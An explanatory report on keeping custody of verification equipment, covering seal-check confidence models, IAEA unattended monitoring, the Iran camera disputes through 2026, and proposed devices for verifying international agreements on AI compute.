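The add-a-gram test detects some false readings but not others. If inspectors measure a 100-gram sample alone and then with a 10-gram standard added, an instrument that reads 10 percent low will show 90 grams and then 99. The standard appears to weigh 9 grams, which reveals the error. An instrument that always subtracts 10 grams will show 90 and then 100, which is exactly the difference the inspectors expect. Random errors of about a gram in each reading could hide even the one-gram discrepancy caused by the 10 percent error.

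Inspectors can also compare several instruments, on the theory that a host is unlikely to have altered them all, or compare related readings from a single instrument. Hatcher and colleagues found it hard to quantify how much assurance comparing several instruments provides.

They judged seals, visual inspection and the substitution of key components to be the most widely applicable techniques, and they recommend choosing among these part by part. Inspectors should visually inspect parts that are simple and visible, and seal parts that are hard to reach and rarely need maintenance. For a complicated part that the operator must reach regularly, it may be best to substitute one from the IAEA's own custody. Replacing the software is often easier than inspecting or sealing it. A good calibration result means little until inspectors have ruled out real-time tampering, because the instrument may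 be accurate only during the calibration.

If inspectors take home the program chip from a stored counter and bring it back on the next visit, they have one fewer part to re-authenticate. But the host will want to certify the chip each time it returns.

### How confidence falls between full examinations

Trust in a device can wear away even when every seal check comes out clean. A simple model shows how. Suppose that in each interval between visits, a host that has not yet altered the device does so with probability *a*, and that the next seal check reveals the alteration with probability *d*. If that check misses it, suppose the later ones do too, because the inspectors are looking at the same skilled repair in the same way. The probability that the host has left the device alone for *n* intervals is

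s = (1 − a)^n

After *n* clean checks, either the host never touched the device, which has probability *s*, or it did and escaped notice, which has probability (1 − d)(1 − s). The chance that the device is sound is therefore

s ÷ (s + (1 − d)(1 − s))

For example, let *a* be 0.2 and *n* be 5. Then *s* is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.328. With a good seal check that catches nine alterations in ten, the result is

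0.328 ÷ (0.328 + 0.1 × 0.672) = 0.83

With a check that catches only half of them, it is

0.328 ÷ (0.328 + 0.5 × 0.672) = 0.49

So the same five clean checks support 83 percent confidence in one case and 49 percent in the other. With no checks, confidence would be 33 percent.

| Clean checks since the last full examination | a = 0.2, d = 0.9 | a = 0.2, d = 0.5 | a = 0.05, d = 0.9 | a = 0.05, d = 0.5 |
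|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 89% | 99% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 78% | 99% | 95% |
| 3 | 91% | 68% | 98% | 92% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% | 97% | 87% |
| 10 | 55% | 19% | 94% | 75% |

An inspecting party that wants at least 90 percent confidence can read its schedule from the table. If it thinks the host alters the device in one interval out of five, the good seal check is sufficient for three visits before a full examination is needed, while the poor check is not sufficient for even one. A better seal, or a more careful inspection of the same seal, is therefore worthwhile because it reduces the number of full examinations.

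The deeper check need not be a complete re-authentication. Suppose confidence has fallen to 49 percent, and the inspectors then compare the software and photograph the boards, which together would reveal nine alterations in ten. If they find nothing, confidence rises to

0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.1 × 0.51) = 0.91

In the model, the 49 percent would have been 77 percent if every later seal check had an independent chance of finding an old alteration. Using a different inspector, another reader or a second seal of another type brings real checks closer to that independence.

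All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody can measure how often a host would tamper, and Johnston's record of defeating seals suggests that *d* could be well below 0.5 when the inspection is hasty. More importantly, a strategic host will not act at a constant rate. It may leave the device alone for years and alter it just before the one inspection where it has something to hide, so a long clean record is poor evidence that the device is intact for that visit. The two probabilities also depend on each other, since a host that expects a 90 percent chance of being caught may never try, while one that has learned to open the seal has little reason not to. The model is therefore more useful for comparing seals and schedules than for stating how trustworthy a particular counter is.

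### What should set the interval

The less time a host needs to alter a device, the more often inspectors have to check it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS HSM Modular Security Requirements* (2021), the version before the current one, offers a way to grade how hard a device is to alter. It assumes that virtually any physical barrier can be defeated with enough time and effort, so it scores attacks by the time, expertise and equipment they require. An attack that reaches a module's protected interior must score at least 26 points, with at least 13 of them for carrying out the attack rather than working out how to do it. The card companies periodically review these scores as attack techniques improve.

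Separating preparation from execution is useful for treaty equipment too. Tolk and Zendel assume that a state can probably obtain its own copy of the equipment and practise on it. If so, the host has done the slow part of the work before it touches the real device, and the inspecting party should base its reauthentication schedule on how long execution takes. White and colleagues at Sandia regard periodic replacement of seals as best practice, even when a seal looks intact, because a seal left in place longer gives an adversary more time to plan an attack on it.

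The interval also cannot be longer than the life of the evidence. The IAEA handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) restricts adhesive seals to temporary uses of 24 hours or less and gives 100 days as the longest a portable surveillance camera can run on its batteries. The electronic optical seal it describes runs for two years on its main batteries, which sit in an outer housing where IAEA staff can replace them easily. A separate emergency battery lasts about ten years, so that the seal can always erase its secret keys if it detects an intrusion.

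In *Safeguards instrumentation for continuous unattended monitoring in plutonium fuel fabrication plants*, Los Alamos described instruments that would store up to a month of data. If nobody collects the data in time, inspectors may lose readings even though the instrument is sound.

Aging can also cause false alarms. White and colleagues built colour-changing loop seals whose wire passes through rubbery plugs. To find out why the seals slowly darkened, the Sandia team made 85 of them in 17 variations. Every seal with plugs aged significantly, and some became dark enough within three or four months, at ordinary temperature and light, for an inspector to mistake them for breached seals. Only seals without plugs still looked fresh after four months, and those cannot hold a wire. An inspecting party that used this prototype would have to visit every few months or accept having to re-authenticate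 devices because their seals had aged.

| Equipment | Published figure | What happens at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Payment security module, 2021 standard | Once a day at least, or continuously | The module tests its own firmware and tamper defences |
| IAEA adhesive seal | 24 hours or less | The seal is no longer suitable |
| Los Alamos instruments for plutonium plants | Up to one month | Data storage is full |
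| IAEA portable camera | Up to 100 days | The batteries run out |
| Sandia prototype colour-changing seal | 3 to 4 months | Aging can look like tampering |
| IAEA electronic optical seal | 2 years | The main batteries run out |

None of these is an interval for full re-authentication. The payment module's daily self-test comes closest in form, but an inspecting party facing a state could not rely on a self-test unless something outside the device confirmed the result.

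Access rights can rule out a schedule that would otherwise make sense. Kouzes and colleagues observe that the quality of authentication depends on how much access to the equipment the negotiated protocols allow. If the treaty does not let inspectors open a case, read a memory chip or take a module home, they cannot do so at any interval, so these rights have to be in the text before anyone needs them. For equipment in continuous use, the same working group expects re-authentication to rely on methods that do not interrupt operations, which excludes most of the deeper checks in the table of what each check can miss.

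Frequent cheap checks and rare expensive ones keep costs down, because the last few percentage points of confidence are the most expensive to gain. Choosing at random which visits include a deep examination also helps, because the inspecting party pays for only one in five visits while the host has to expect that any visit could include one.

The payment card industry faces the same question with millions of card readers in shops, where, as with treaty equipment, a stranger may tamper with them or swap them. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Are point-of-interaction devices required to be physically secured* explains that shops must keep an up-to-date list of their card readers, inspect them periodically for tampering and substitution, and train staff to watch for both. The rules set no universal interval. According to WithPCI's *9.5.1.2.1 The frequency of periodic POI device inspections*,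 which reproduces the requirement, each business uses its own risk analysis to decide how often and how thoroughly to inspect.

The approval of a terminal's design does have an expiry date, but that date has been extended. In September 2025 the PCI Security Standards Council's *Extension of Expiration of PCI PTS POI v5 Devices* (2025) moved the date for one generation of terminals from 30 April 2026 to 30 April 2027, because businesses worldwide were having trouble deploying replacements. Even after expiry, the individual card companies decide whether a terminal may stay in use, according to the Council's *What are the expiry dates for PTS POI device approvals?* A treaty with a fixed date for re-authentication would come under similar pressure. If a pandemic or a political dispute stopped the visits, the date would pass with the counters still in storage, and the inspecting party would have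 to judge them by the state of their seals and records.

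## Equipment left running in nuclear plants

Treaty counters sit idle between inspections, so custody only has to keep them unchanged. The IAEA also installs instruments that run while no inspector is there, so custody has to protect their readings as well as the hardware. The agency calls this unattended monitoring, or remote monitoring if the instrument also sends its data off the site. The IAEA's 2011 handbook lists systems that count neutrons and gamma rays as fuel passes a fixed point, weigh cylinders of uranium or track the volume of liquid in a tank. In 2009 the agency had 1,133 video cameras in place and made 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities. That is an average of fewer than four visits per facility, so almost all the time only the operator's staff were with the equipment.

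### One reading, from the sensor to Vienna

In a plant that moves spent fuel along a corridor, the IAEA might fix a neutron detector to the wall. When a cask passes, neutrons striking the detector produce small electrical pulses. A cable carries the pulses to a cabinet, where one module counts them and passes the totals to an industrial computer. The computer stores the totals and, at regular intervals, sends them to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna or to a regional office. A battery keeps the cabinet running through short power cuts.

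A host could interfere with the reading at any point on the way.

| Where the reading is | What a host could do | Main protection | What the protection leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the detector | Shield the cask, or take it by another route | A camera that covers the corridor | The host may find a way around both |
| Inside the detector | Alter the electronics | Sealed tamper-indicating housing | Inspectors have to visit to examine it |
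| On the cable | Cut in and supply artificial pulses | Tamper-indicating conduit, a pipe that shows damage | The conduit may be long and hard to reach |
| In the cabinet | Change the software or copy the secret key | Sealed cabinet with intrusion sensors | Skilled entry that defeats both |
| On the way to Vienna | Edit, replay or block the data | Digital signature, time stamp, encryption | The host can still block the data |

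A digital signature is a code that the computer calculates from the reading and a secret key. Staff in Vienna check the code against the reading, and the two will not match if anyone has changed a digit on the way. Tolk and Zendel also expect data authentication to show that the reading comes from the right period. Without that, a host could save the signed readings from a quiet night and send them again while it moved fuel. Encryption is a separate step that keeps the host from reading the data.

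With these measures in place, the data link to Vienna hardly needs guarding. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) mentions at least one installation where signed data cross the host country's network and are stored on its computers.

False pulses from the cable, like the output of a doctored circuit, will still receive a valid signature. Tolk and colleagues therefore want sealed enclosures or conduit around everything up to the point of signing: sensors, cables carrying raw data, cabinets that process unsigned data, and the stored keys. The keys need particular care, because a host that copied one could sign invented readings without touching the instrument again.

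Signatures and seals cannot reveal shielding in front of the detector, so inspectors also need cameras or other detectors covering the same spot. These add less assurance if they share a cabinet or power supply, since one fault can then disable them all.

### The price of a long cable

Tolk and colleagues describe a plant designed with long cables between the sensors and the electronics that digitized their signals. Nobody enclosed the cables in tamper-indicating conduit during construction, so workers later had to fit several hundred metres of it into the finished building. Cable can be pulled through only a limited length of conduit at a time, so the conduit also needed junction boxes, each with its own seal. Placing the electronics nearer the sensors would have avoided much of this work and the later inspections it required.

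Those inspections are a continuing expense. Three hundred metres of conduit five centimetres across has a surface of about 47 square metres, more than eight times that of a cabinet two metres tall and 60 centimetres square. Some of the conduit will run along ceilings and behind pipes. Tolk and colleagues note that inspectors may need scaffolding and that the operator has to provide an escort each time.

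They call for a plan that combines systematic and random inspection of the tamper-indicating surfaces. If inspectors visit four times a year, examine a random tenth of the conduit each time and always recognize a repaired cut when they see one, they have a 34 percent chance of finding a given cut within a year and a 72 percent chance within three. For equipment that stays in place, more time also gives inspectors more chances to find a cut, provided that the evidence lasts and the host cannot replace the damaged section. However, a false reading in the first month would still enter the agency's accounts long before anyone found the cut.

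Signing data at the sensor reduces the problem, because signed data can travel over an ordinary cable. The designer has to decide this early. Tolk and Zendel found that adding authentication features to a finished design was expensive and might be impossible, and Tolk and colleagues add that retrofitting the building can interrupt production. Both papers recommend that the IAEA take part while the plant is still being designed. The agency also requires a vulnerability review before it authorizes any equipment for safeguards use. Finding a flaw at that stage costs much less than finding it after the equipment has been installed behind a wall.

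Tolk and colleagues also want the equipment kept in sealed enclosures when it is off the wall, if an unauthorized person might reach it during shipment, installation or storage outside approved places. A locked cabinet is enough only if someone has certified the cabinet and lock as a tamper-indicating enclosure or other measures give equal protection.

### What a host can learn over the years

New START allowed the host's experts eight hours to examine an inspector's neutron counter at the airport, under observation. A plant operator may have an IAEA instrument on site for decades. The operator cannot open the instrument but can study how it behaves. Tolk and Zendel assume an adversary with ample time at the site to try different scenarios and watch the results. This adversary can measure faint electromagnetic emissions from the electronics, for example to learn when a measurement is taking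 place, and can build sophisticated radiation sources to imitate nuclear material.

Such experiments help the host only if it can see how the instrument responded. The two authors therefore treat any unencrypted data that leaves a sealed enclosure as shared with the host. They give the example of a portal monitor or motion sensor that switches on a camera. If the host can detect the switching signal, its staff can walk past at different speeds until they know what the sensor will miss. The IAEA has to disguise the signal, perhaps by sending dummy signals at irregular times. The host also takes a risk by experimenting, because the instrument records the resulting strange readings and analysts in Vienna may ask about them.

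Reports on the instrument's own condition raise the same difficulty. A system that checks itself for faults and tampering can alert the agency to a failed detector long before the next visit, but if the host can read those reports, it also learns when the detector isn't working. Tolk and Zendel consider this a particular problem for seals, because a host that knows a seal has failed can open it without leaving a record. Encrypting the reports helps, but the host can still guess that something has failed when the agency asks permission to send a technician. A second measure covering the same spot is safer than relying on keeping failures secret.

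### Sharing instruments with the operator

A plant operator needs many of the same measurements as inspectors, and in a large automated plant the instruments are expensive and sit deep inside the process. Joint-use equipment, which both the operator and the inspectorate rely on, saves them from buying everything twice. Tolk and Zendel describe sharing as the only viable solution for such plants. It also reduces radiation exposure, because fewer people have to go in. But they note that sharing casts doubt on the IAEA's independence, and that knowing exactly how well the safeguards instruments perform helps an operator who wants to cheat.

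When an instrument breaks, an operator whose production depends on it wants its own technicians to repair it that night, but the operator may not touch the sealed equipment without an inspector present. Tolk and colleagues add that IAEA staff must do all maintenance on the parts that matter for security. The operator saves the cost of that maintenance but may have to wait for someone to arrive from another country. Software updates need the IAEA's advance approval and may require a new vulnerability review.

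The operator may also have to wait for the data. Instruments of this kind are accurate to within a few percent, according to the handbook. Suppose a canister holds 2 kilograms of plutonium and the instrument reads 1.96. An operator who sees that figure before declaring can declare 1.96 kilograms, remove 40 grams, and match the inspectors' record. Two hundred canisters with readings that low would yield 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The agency therefore withholds its readings until the operator has declared. Tolk and colleagues accept that a plant which cannot tolerate the delay may be unsuitable for joint use.

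Tolk and Zendel report that frustrated partners often ask, "Why don't you trust us?" They answer that the access requested would let the partners alter the equipment or the data, and the IAEA could then no longer defend its conclusions as independent. When people ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the agency's equipment, they write, "I don't know" is the only valid answer if the protections are inadequate.

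Tolk and colleagues propose several ways to ease the conflict, all of which aim at fewer visits:

- **Simpler upkeep.** Engineers design the equipment so that it seldom needs inspection.
- **Early signing.** Signing data close to the sensor leaves fewer enclosures to examine and fewer seals to replace.
- **Active detection.** With several layers of sensors that report intrusion, inspectors may need to look at the passive surfaces only to resolve anomalies.
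- **Remote maintenance.** If the operator agrees to an encrypted connection, the IAEA may be able to install updates from its own offices.

The last two remedies have drawbacks. If inspectors stop examining the surfaces, no other check would catch an intruder who fools the sensors, so a few random physical checks remain worthwhile. A connection that lets the agency change software from Vienna could let an attacker with stolen credentials do the same without breaking a seal, and the host has to accept that foreigners can alter a device in its plant while no one is watching. None of the remedies repairs a dead detector, so the parties can only agree beforehand who will come, how soon, and what the plant may do in the meantime. Tolk and Zendel want the joint-use agreement to settle calibration and routine maintenance in advance.

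Inspectors and operators at some plants can avoid sharing an instrument. The IAEA handbook describes a pressure gauge in a tamper-indicating case that inspectors connect to a tank's probes in parallel with the operator's own gauge. The operator can repair its gauge at any time, and the two readings can be compared. Both gauges depend on the same probes and pipes, so inspectors still have to know that nobody has altered those. Where an operator's instrument does not meet the requirements for joint use, Tolk and Zendel would let the IAEA use the instrument's data to check for consistency with other evidence.

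### When the data stop

Unlike a counter in a storeroom, permanent equipment that sends data to Vienna can lose its connection. When that happens, analysts cannot tell remotely whether the phone line was cut, the power failed, the computer crashed or the host unplugged the cable to work on the cabinet. An intruder who wants to keep an alarm from reaching Vienna would attack the line first. The inspecting party should therefore treat a lost link as a gap in custody from the minute it begins, even if there is an innocent explanation, and record when it started, how long it lasted and what reason the host gave.

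How much inspectors can recover depends on what kept running. If only the link failed, the cabinet has gone on storing signed readings, and inspectors can collect them on their next visit if they find the enclosure intact. If the battery also ran down, the record has a gap that a camera or a seal might cover. If the host opened the enclosure, signatures made since then are weak evidence, because the host may have the key. Tolk and colleagues require every safeguards system to have a plan for re-establishing its authenticity after a possible breach.

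Inspectors can sometimes re-establish what they know about the material without finding out what happened to the equipment. The IAEA handbook describes a system for dry storage casks of spent fuel whose seals and cameras have had a gap in coverage. A motor draws a radiation detector up a tube inside the cask, and inspectors compare the resulting profile with an earlier one, allowing for radioactive decay. If the two match, the fuel is still there and undisturbed. Similarly, a laser scanner can show to within millimetres whether anyone has changed the layout of pipework in heavily shielded rooms since the plant was built.

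Both methods need a baseline and an object that stays in place, so they don't help when the equipment was installed to count items that a workshop made and then sent elsewhere, as the IAEA's cameras in Iran were.

### The cameras at Karaj

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers gave the IAEA more monitoring rights than Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement did. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the extra measures on 23 February 2021. Two days earlier, Iran and the agency had agreed to keep the cameras and monitors running for up to three months, which they later extended to 24 June. The recordings would stay in Iran, sealed and in the agency's custody. The agency gave up access to the data, but if Iran returned to the deal, it could review the recordings and re-establish continuity of knowledge.

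Four of the cameras watched a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made rotor tubes and bellows, the spinning parts of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. After an incident there on 23 June 2021, Iran removed the cameras. It did not reply when the IAEA asked in July to see them, but showed them to inspectors on 4 September. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), dated 7 September, reports that one was destroyed, another was badly damaged, and two looked intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. The inspectors recovered the storage media from the other three and sealed them without examining them.

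In August, the IAEA told Iran that monitoring equipment which does not regularly send data to Vienna must be serviced at least every three months. The remaining equipment would reach that limit around 24 August. Iran let inspectors service the equipment and change the storage media from 20 to 22 September, everywhere except Karaj. The IAEA reported that, four days later, Iran turned inspectors away from the Karaj workshop.

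The IAEA and Iran had agreed that the removed storage media would stay in Iran under both parties' seals. This was a small version of dual-key storage, meant to keep either side from accessing the recordings alone.

Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* describes the June incident as an apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blamed on Israel. According to the IAEA's *Vérification et contrôle en République islamique d'Iran* (2021), the French text of its November report, Iran's security and judicial authorities were investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras. Iran asked the agency to waive the cameras' legal immunity so that the investigators could work on them. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, rejected the idea that the cameras had helped the attackers. He said they were commercially available models that the agency checked on delivery and controlled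 from then on. He did not waive the immunity but agreed to let Iranian officials inspect the cameras with IAEA inspectors present.

The dispute ended in December. The IAEA agreed to provide a sample camera and technical information for Iranian officials to analyse, again with inspectors watching, and Iran agreed that the agency could reinstall cameras at Karaj before the end of the month. *AEOI spokesman* (2021), from Iran's state news agency IRNA, quotes an official who presented the judicial, security and technical review as a condition for reinstalling them. New START had also let the host study a sample, but in private and before the first use. At Karaj, the host wanted to certify a type of device that had already been running in its buildings for years. An inspectorate with permanent equipment should expect such requests, because any accident or leak near a device can revive the host's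 doubts.

Grossi also showed a camera to journalists. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran-style nuke monitoring camera* reports that he called a cyberattack impossible because the camera is not connected to any network, and demonstrated how physical tampering would leave a trace. This isolation addressed Iran's fear of spying, but it also made the agency depend on visits. If the cameras had transmitted signed pictures, the agency would have known within hours that something had happened at Karaj, and the pictures already sent would have been safe from explosion or theft.

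The workshop had no working IAEA cameras for about six months, and the agency could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in that time. In January 2022 Iran moved production to Esfahan. According to a Reuters report carried by Sawt Beirut, the agency sealed the machines at Karaj and removed its cameras, and diplomats said it was unclear whether Iran had secretly diverted equipment during the gap. With the new seals, the agency could verify that nobody used the machines from then on, but not what they had produced before.

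### The removal of 2022 and what the IAEA could recover

On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would remove the equipment that went beyond its ordinary safeguards obligations: 27 cameras, an instrument that monitored enrichment at the Natanz plant and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. Inspectors took everything down between 9 and 11 June (IAEA, 2022) and stored it, along with the recordings, at the sites under IAEA seals. About 40 cameras covered by the ordinary agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*, so the IAEA lost roughly two in five of its cameras in the country.

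The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), written while the equipment was being removed, states that the agency could no longer regain full continuity of knowledge about rotor tubes and bellows because of the recordings lost at Karaj. But if Iran returned to the deal, the surviving recordings would let inspectors check whether its declarations were consistent with everything else they knew, provided that the stored data remained sealed and the equipment was reinstalled within three to four weeks.

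The deadline passed. In September, Grossi told the agency's board that a return to the deal would now require the IAEA to apply additional measures and Iran to provide comprehensive and accurate records. The agency would also have to establish how complete and accurate its own recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 were. Even then, he said, considerable challenges would remain. Although the recordings came from the agency's own cameras and were kept under its own seals, they still needed authentication after more than a year in Iran.

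If each camera signed its pictures and the keys stayed secret, Iran could not have edited a recording unnoticed. But it could still have obscured a lens, cut the power or lost a memory card, and a signature cannot recover missing pictures. The analysts would have to account for every interval in the record and decide whether each gap was caused by a fault.

The IAEA put cameras back in the Esfahan workshops on 2 and 3 May 2023, almost eleven months after inspectors had removed them. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) warned that they would be effective only if the agency first regained a satisfactory understanding of how many rotor tubes and bellows Iran had. The cameras could record new production, but without a count of the existing parts nobody could tell whether that production matched Iran's inventory. The agency had not yet reviewed the older recordings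 or agreed with Iran on access to the new ones. The enrichment monitors it installed at Fordow and at a pilot plant in Natanz were still being calibrated at the end of May.

### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In September Grossi told the board that the attacks had led to a complete suspension of inspection work (IAEA, 2025). He had just signed an agreement in Cairo with Iran's foreign minister on how to resume it. Two months later the agency reported that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, which Iran had publicly declared void (*IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Arms Control Today).

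Some inspections took place. *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, from the Iranian news agency IMNA, quotes Grossi as saying in November 2025 that Iran had given access to almost all the unaffected facilities in Tehran. The bombed sites remained closed. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. At the end of that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

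By June 2026 the IAEA had gone nearly a year without verifying Iran's enriched uranium. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), as quoted by The Korea Times (2026), describes the lack of access as "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice" and acknowledges a loss of continuity of knowledge over Iran's declared uranium. In September the board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with 23 members in favour and Russia, China and Niger against. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) cites a former IAEA official and a former American diplomat who said that the agency had sometimes played down problems to avoid confrontation. If so, the written record of custody in Iran may understate some earlier lapses.

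The agency's latest report came in November. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran refused to discuss monitoring while it faced threats of attack, but reaffirmed its commitment to resume safeguards once conditions allowed. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September. The AP calls Bushehr the only facility inspected since June 2025, which conflicts with Grossi's account of the visits in Tehran. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

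Any instruments and seals that the IAEA still had at the bombed sites have therefore gone without a visit for 17 months, more than five times the longest allowed gap between visits for equipment that does not send data to Vienna. The 2023 enrichment monitors were at Fordow and Natanz, the two enrichment sites that the strikes damaged, and the agency has not been able to check whether they survived. Even an undamaged monitor would have been in the host's sole custody for all 17 months, with its signing key inside.

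Inspectors have a better chance of accounting for the uranium than for the centrifuge parts, because they had measured the uranium before the war. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent was 440.9 kilograms, and under IAEA guidelines inspectors should verify such material every month. If Iran presents the containers, inspectors can weigh and measure them again without relying on any instrument left behind. They have no earlier measurements from a new enrichment plant in Isfahan, which Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began, and the IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

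## Devices installed in data centers

The IAEA has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide, according to a count quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text. If states agreed to limit artificial intelligence and wanted to check on each other, a single large data center might need more devices than that. Companies train the most advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips that work together for months. To verify a limit on training, or a rule that models must pass safety tests before release, inspectors would have to know how those chips had been used.

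*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work. The other three rely on security features inside the AI chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand attack by a state, and replacing millions of chips would be very expensive. Much of the research therefore concerns separate devices that engineers could add to existing data centers. The literature usually calls the host the "prover" and the inspecting party the "verifier".

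### What each device would report

| Device | What it records | What it reports | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Data passing between servers, or between the data center and the outside world | Hashes of the data | The inspecting party, with a copy to the host |
| Analog sensor | Power draw, temperature, electromagnetic emissions | Measurements to compare with the declared work | Secured computers that the inspecting party relies on |
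| Trusted computers on site | Samples of the host's data, models and code | A short verdict | Both parties |
| Protected module on an AI chip | The chip's instructions and data transfers | Logs for audit; it may also block forbidden work | Whoever the agreement names |

A network tap copies the data on a cable. No company would let a rival state read its customers' messages or its models' code, so recent designs report only hashes of the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every link between a data center and the outside world. When a customer asks a chatbot a question, for example, both the question and the answer pass through the gateway. The gateway calculates hashes of the traffic and sends them to the inspecting party along a dedicated optical fibre. A passive splitter on that fibre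 gives the host a copy of the signal. The host has the original data, so it can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the gateway is sending nothing else.

Later, the inspecting party picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. A host that has run undeclared work and sent out the results must either produce the incriminating data or fail the check.

The gateway also has to prevent the host from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. It overwrites the unused fields in each data packet with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Both parties contribute to the random numbers, as they can when drawing a spare counter, so neither controls them. A host could still leak some information, because small rounding differences make a model's answers hard to reproduce exactly, and it could hide a message in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate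 that, at worst, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system in which the data that the inspecting party requests stays in the building and goes into a closed room. The room holds at least three small computer clusters: one that the host trusts, one that the inspecting party trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster repeats the computation that the host claims to have done and checks it against the agreement. The room releases a verdict only if the clusters agree, and splitters send it to both parties. If the clusters find a violation, the verdict might contain only the hashes of the suspicious data.

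Analog sensors reveal much less about the content of the work. Baker and colleagues propose using them to compare a data center's energy use with its declared jobs. If those jobs should have used eight megawatt-hours on a day when the meters recorded ten, the host has to explain the other two. The method requires a good estimate of how much energy each job needs, and researchers have not yet solved that problem.

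The most intrusive proposal attaches a second processor to the AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip, so it could count the chip's calculations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a technical report on the design, covers one version for new hardware and another for retrofitting. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that the processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip connects to, and that the enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

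The host has another reason to examine a module that can stop a chip, because a rival who gained control of many modules could shut down the data center. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve any order to stop chips.

### What each party needs to know about the devices

Both parties need to authenticate or certify these devices, as they did with treaty neutron counters, because the host fears a hidden transmitter and the inspecting party fears a hidden switch. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on designs that are as simple as possible, open to public study and identical on both sides, and perhaps develop them together.

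The host would scan the devices to confirm that they match the agreed design, take apart a random sample, and oversee manufacture and assembly. It would also physically limit what each device can transmit and how much. In many cases this would mean keeping the devices off the internet, which would also prevent the inspecting party from sending a command to thousands of them at once.

The inspecting party would rely on a supply chain it trusts, its own study of the design, and tamper-evident enclosures. Its inspectors would routinely examine a random sample of the enclosures, accompanied by the host's representatives as in nuclear arms control. Baker and colleagues propose that the devices would ideally also resist tampering.

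A few bad devices matter much more to the host than to the inspecting party. One altered power meter among thousands barely changes the inspecting party's total. But a single device with a hidden transmitter could leak a trade secret, and a host that takes apart a random sample would probably miss that device. The host therefore relies mainly on safeguards that apply to every device, such as the splitter that copies all outgoing traffic.

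Cankaya would not rely on seals alone, because he doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that a highly capable state has not tampered with hardware it controls. He sorts the checks by how often they are needed. Cameras, sensors or guards would continuously monitor the building's exterior, the people who enter and the equipment they touch, the tap cables, and any suspicious radio or sound emissions. Inspectors would examine seals and simple optical parts at random intervals. He would never fully trust a chip from outside the relying party's country, even after inspection. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can alter a chip in ways that are nearly undetectable even with an electron microscope.

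Optical splitters are easier to check because they contain no logic, only fused glass fibres. Cankaya suggests making such parts quick to swap, so that inspectors can choose one without notice and take it to a laboratory. A replacement goes in immediately, so the link keeps running.

### Prototypes, but no agreement

As of early December 2026, no such device appears to be in use under an agreement between states. China and the United States are setting up a formal dialogue on AI and an emergency channel for incidents (Brookings, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, 2026). At their November summit in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier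 AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, says that the verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding mutually acceptable ones will take more research and testing.

Similar equipment is already common in other fields. Cankaya notes that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to tap, time-stamp and record its trading network in Frankfurt, where European rules require time-stamped trading records. The exchange runs those taps itself, and they are not designed to resist a government trying to corrupt them.

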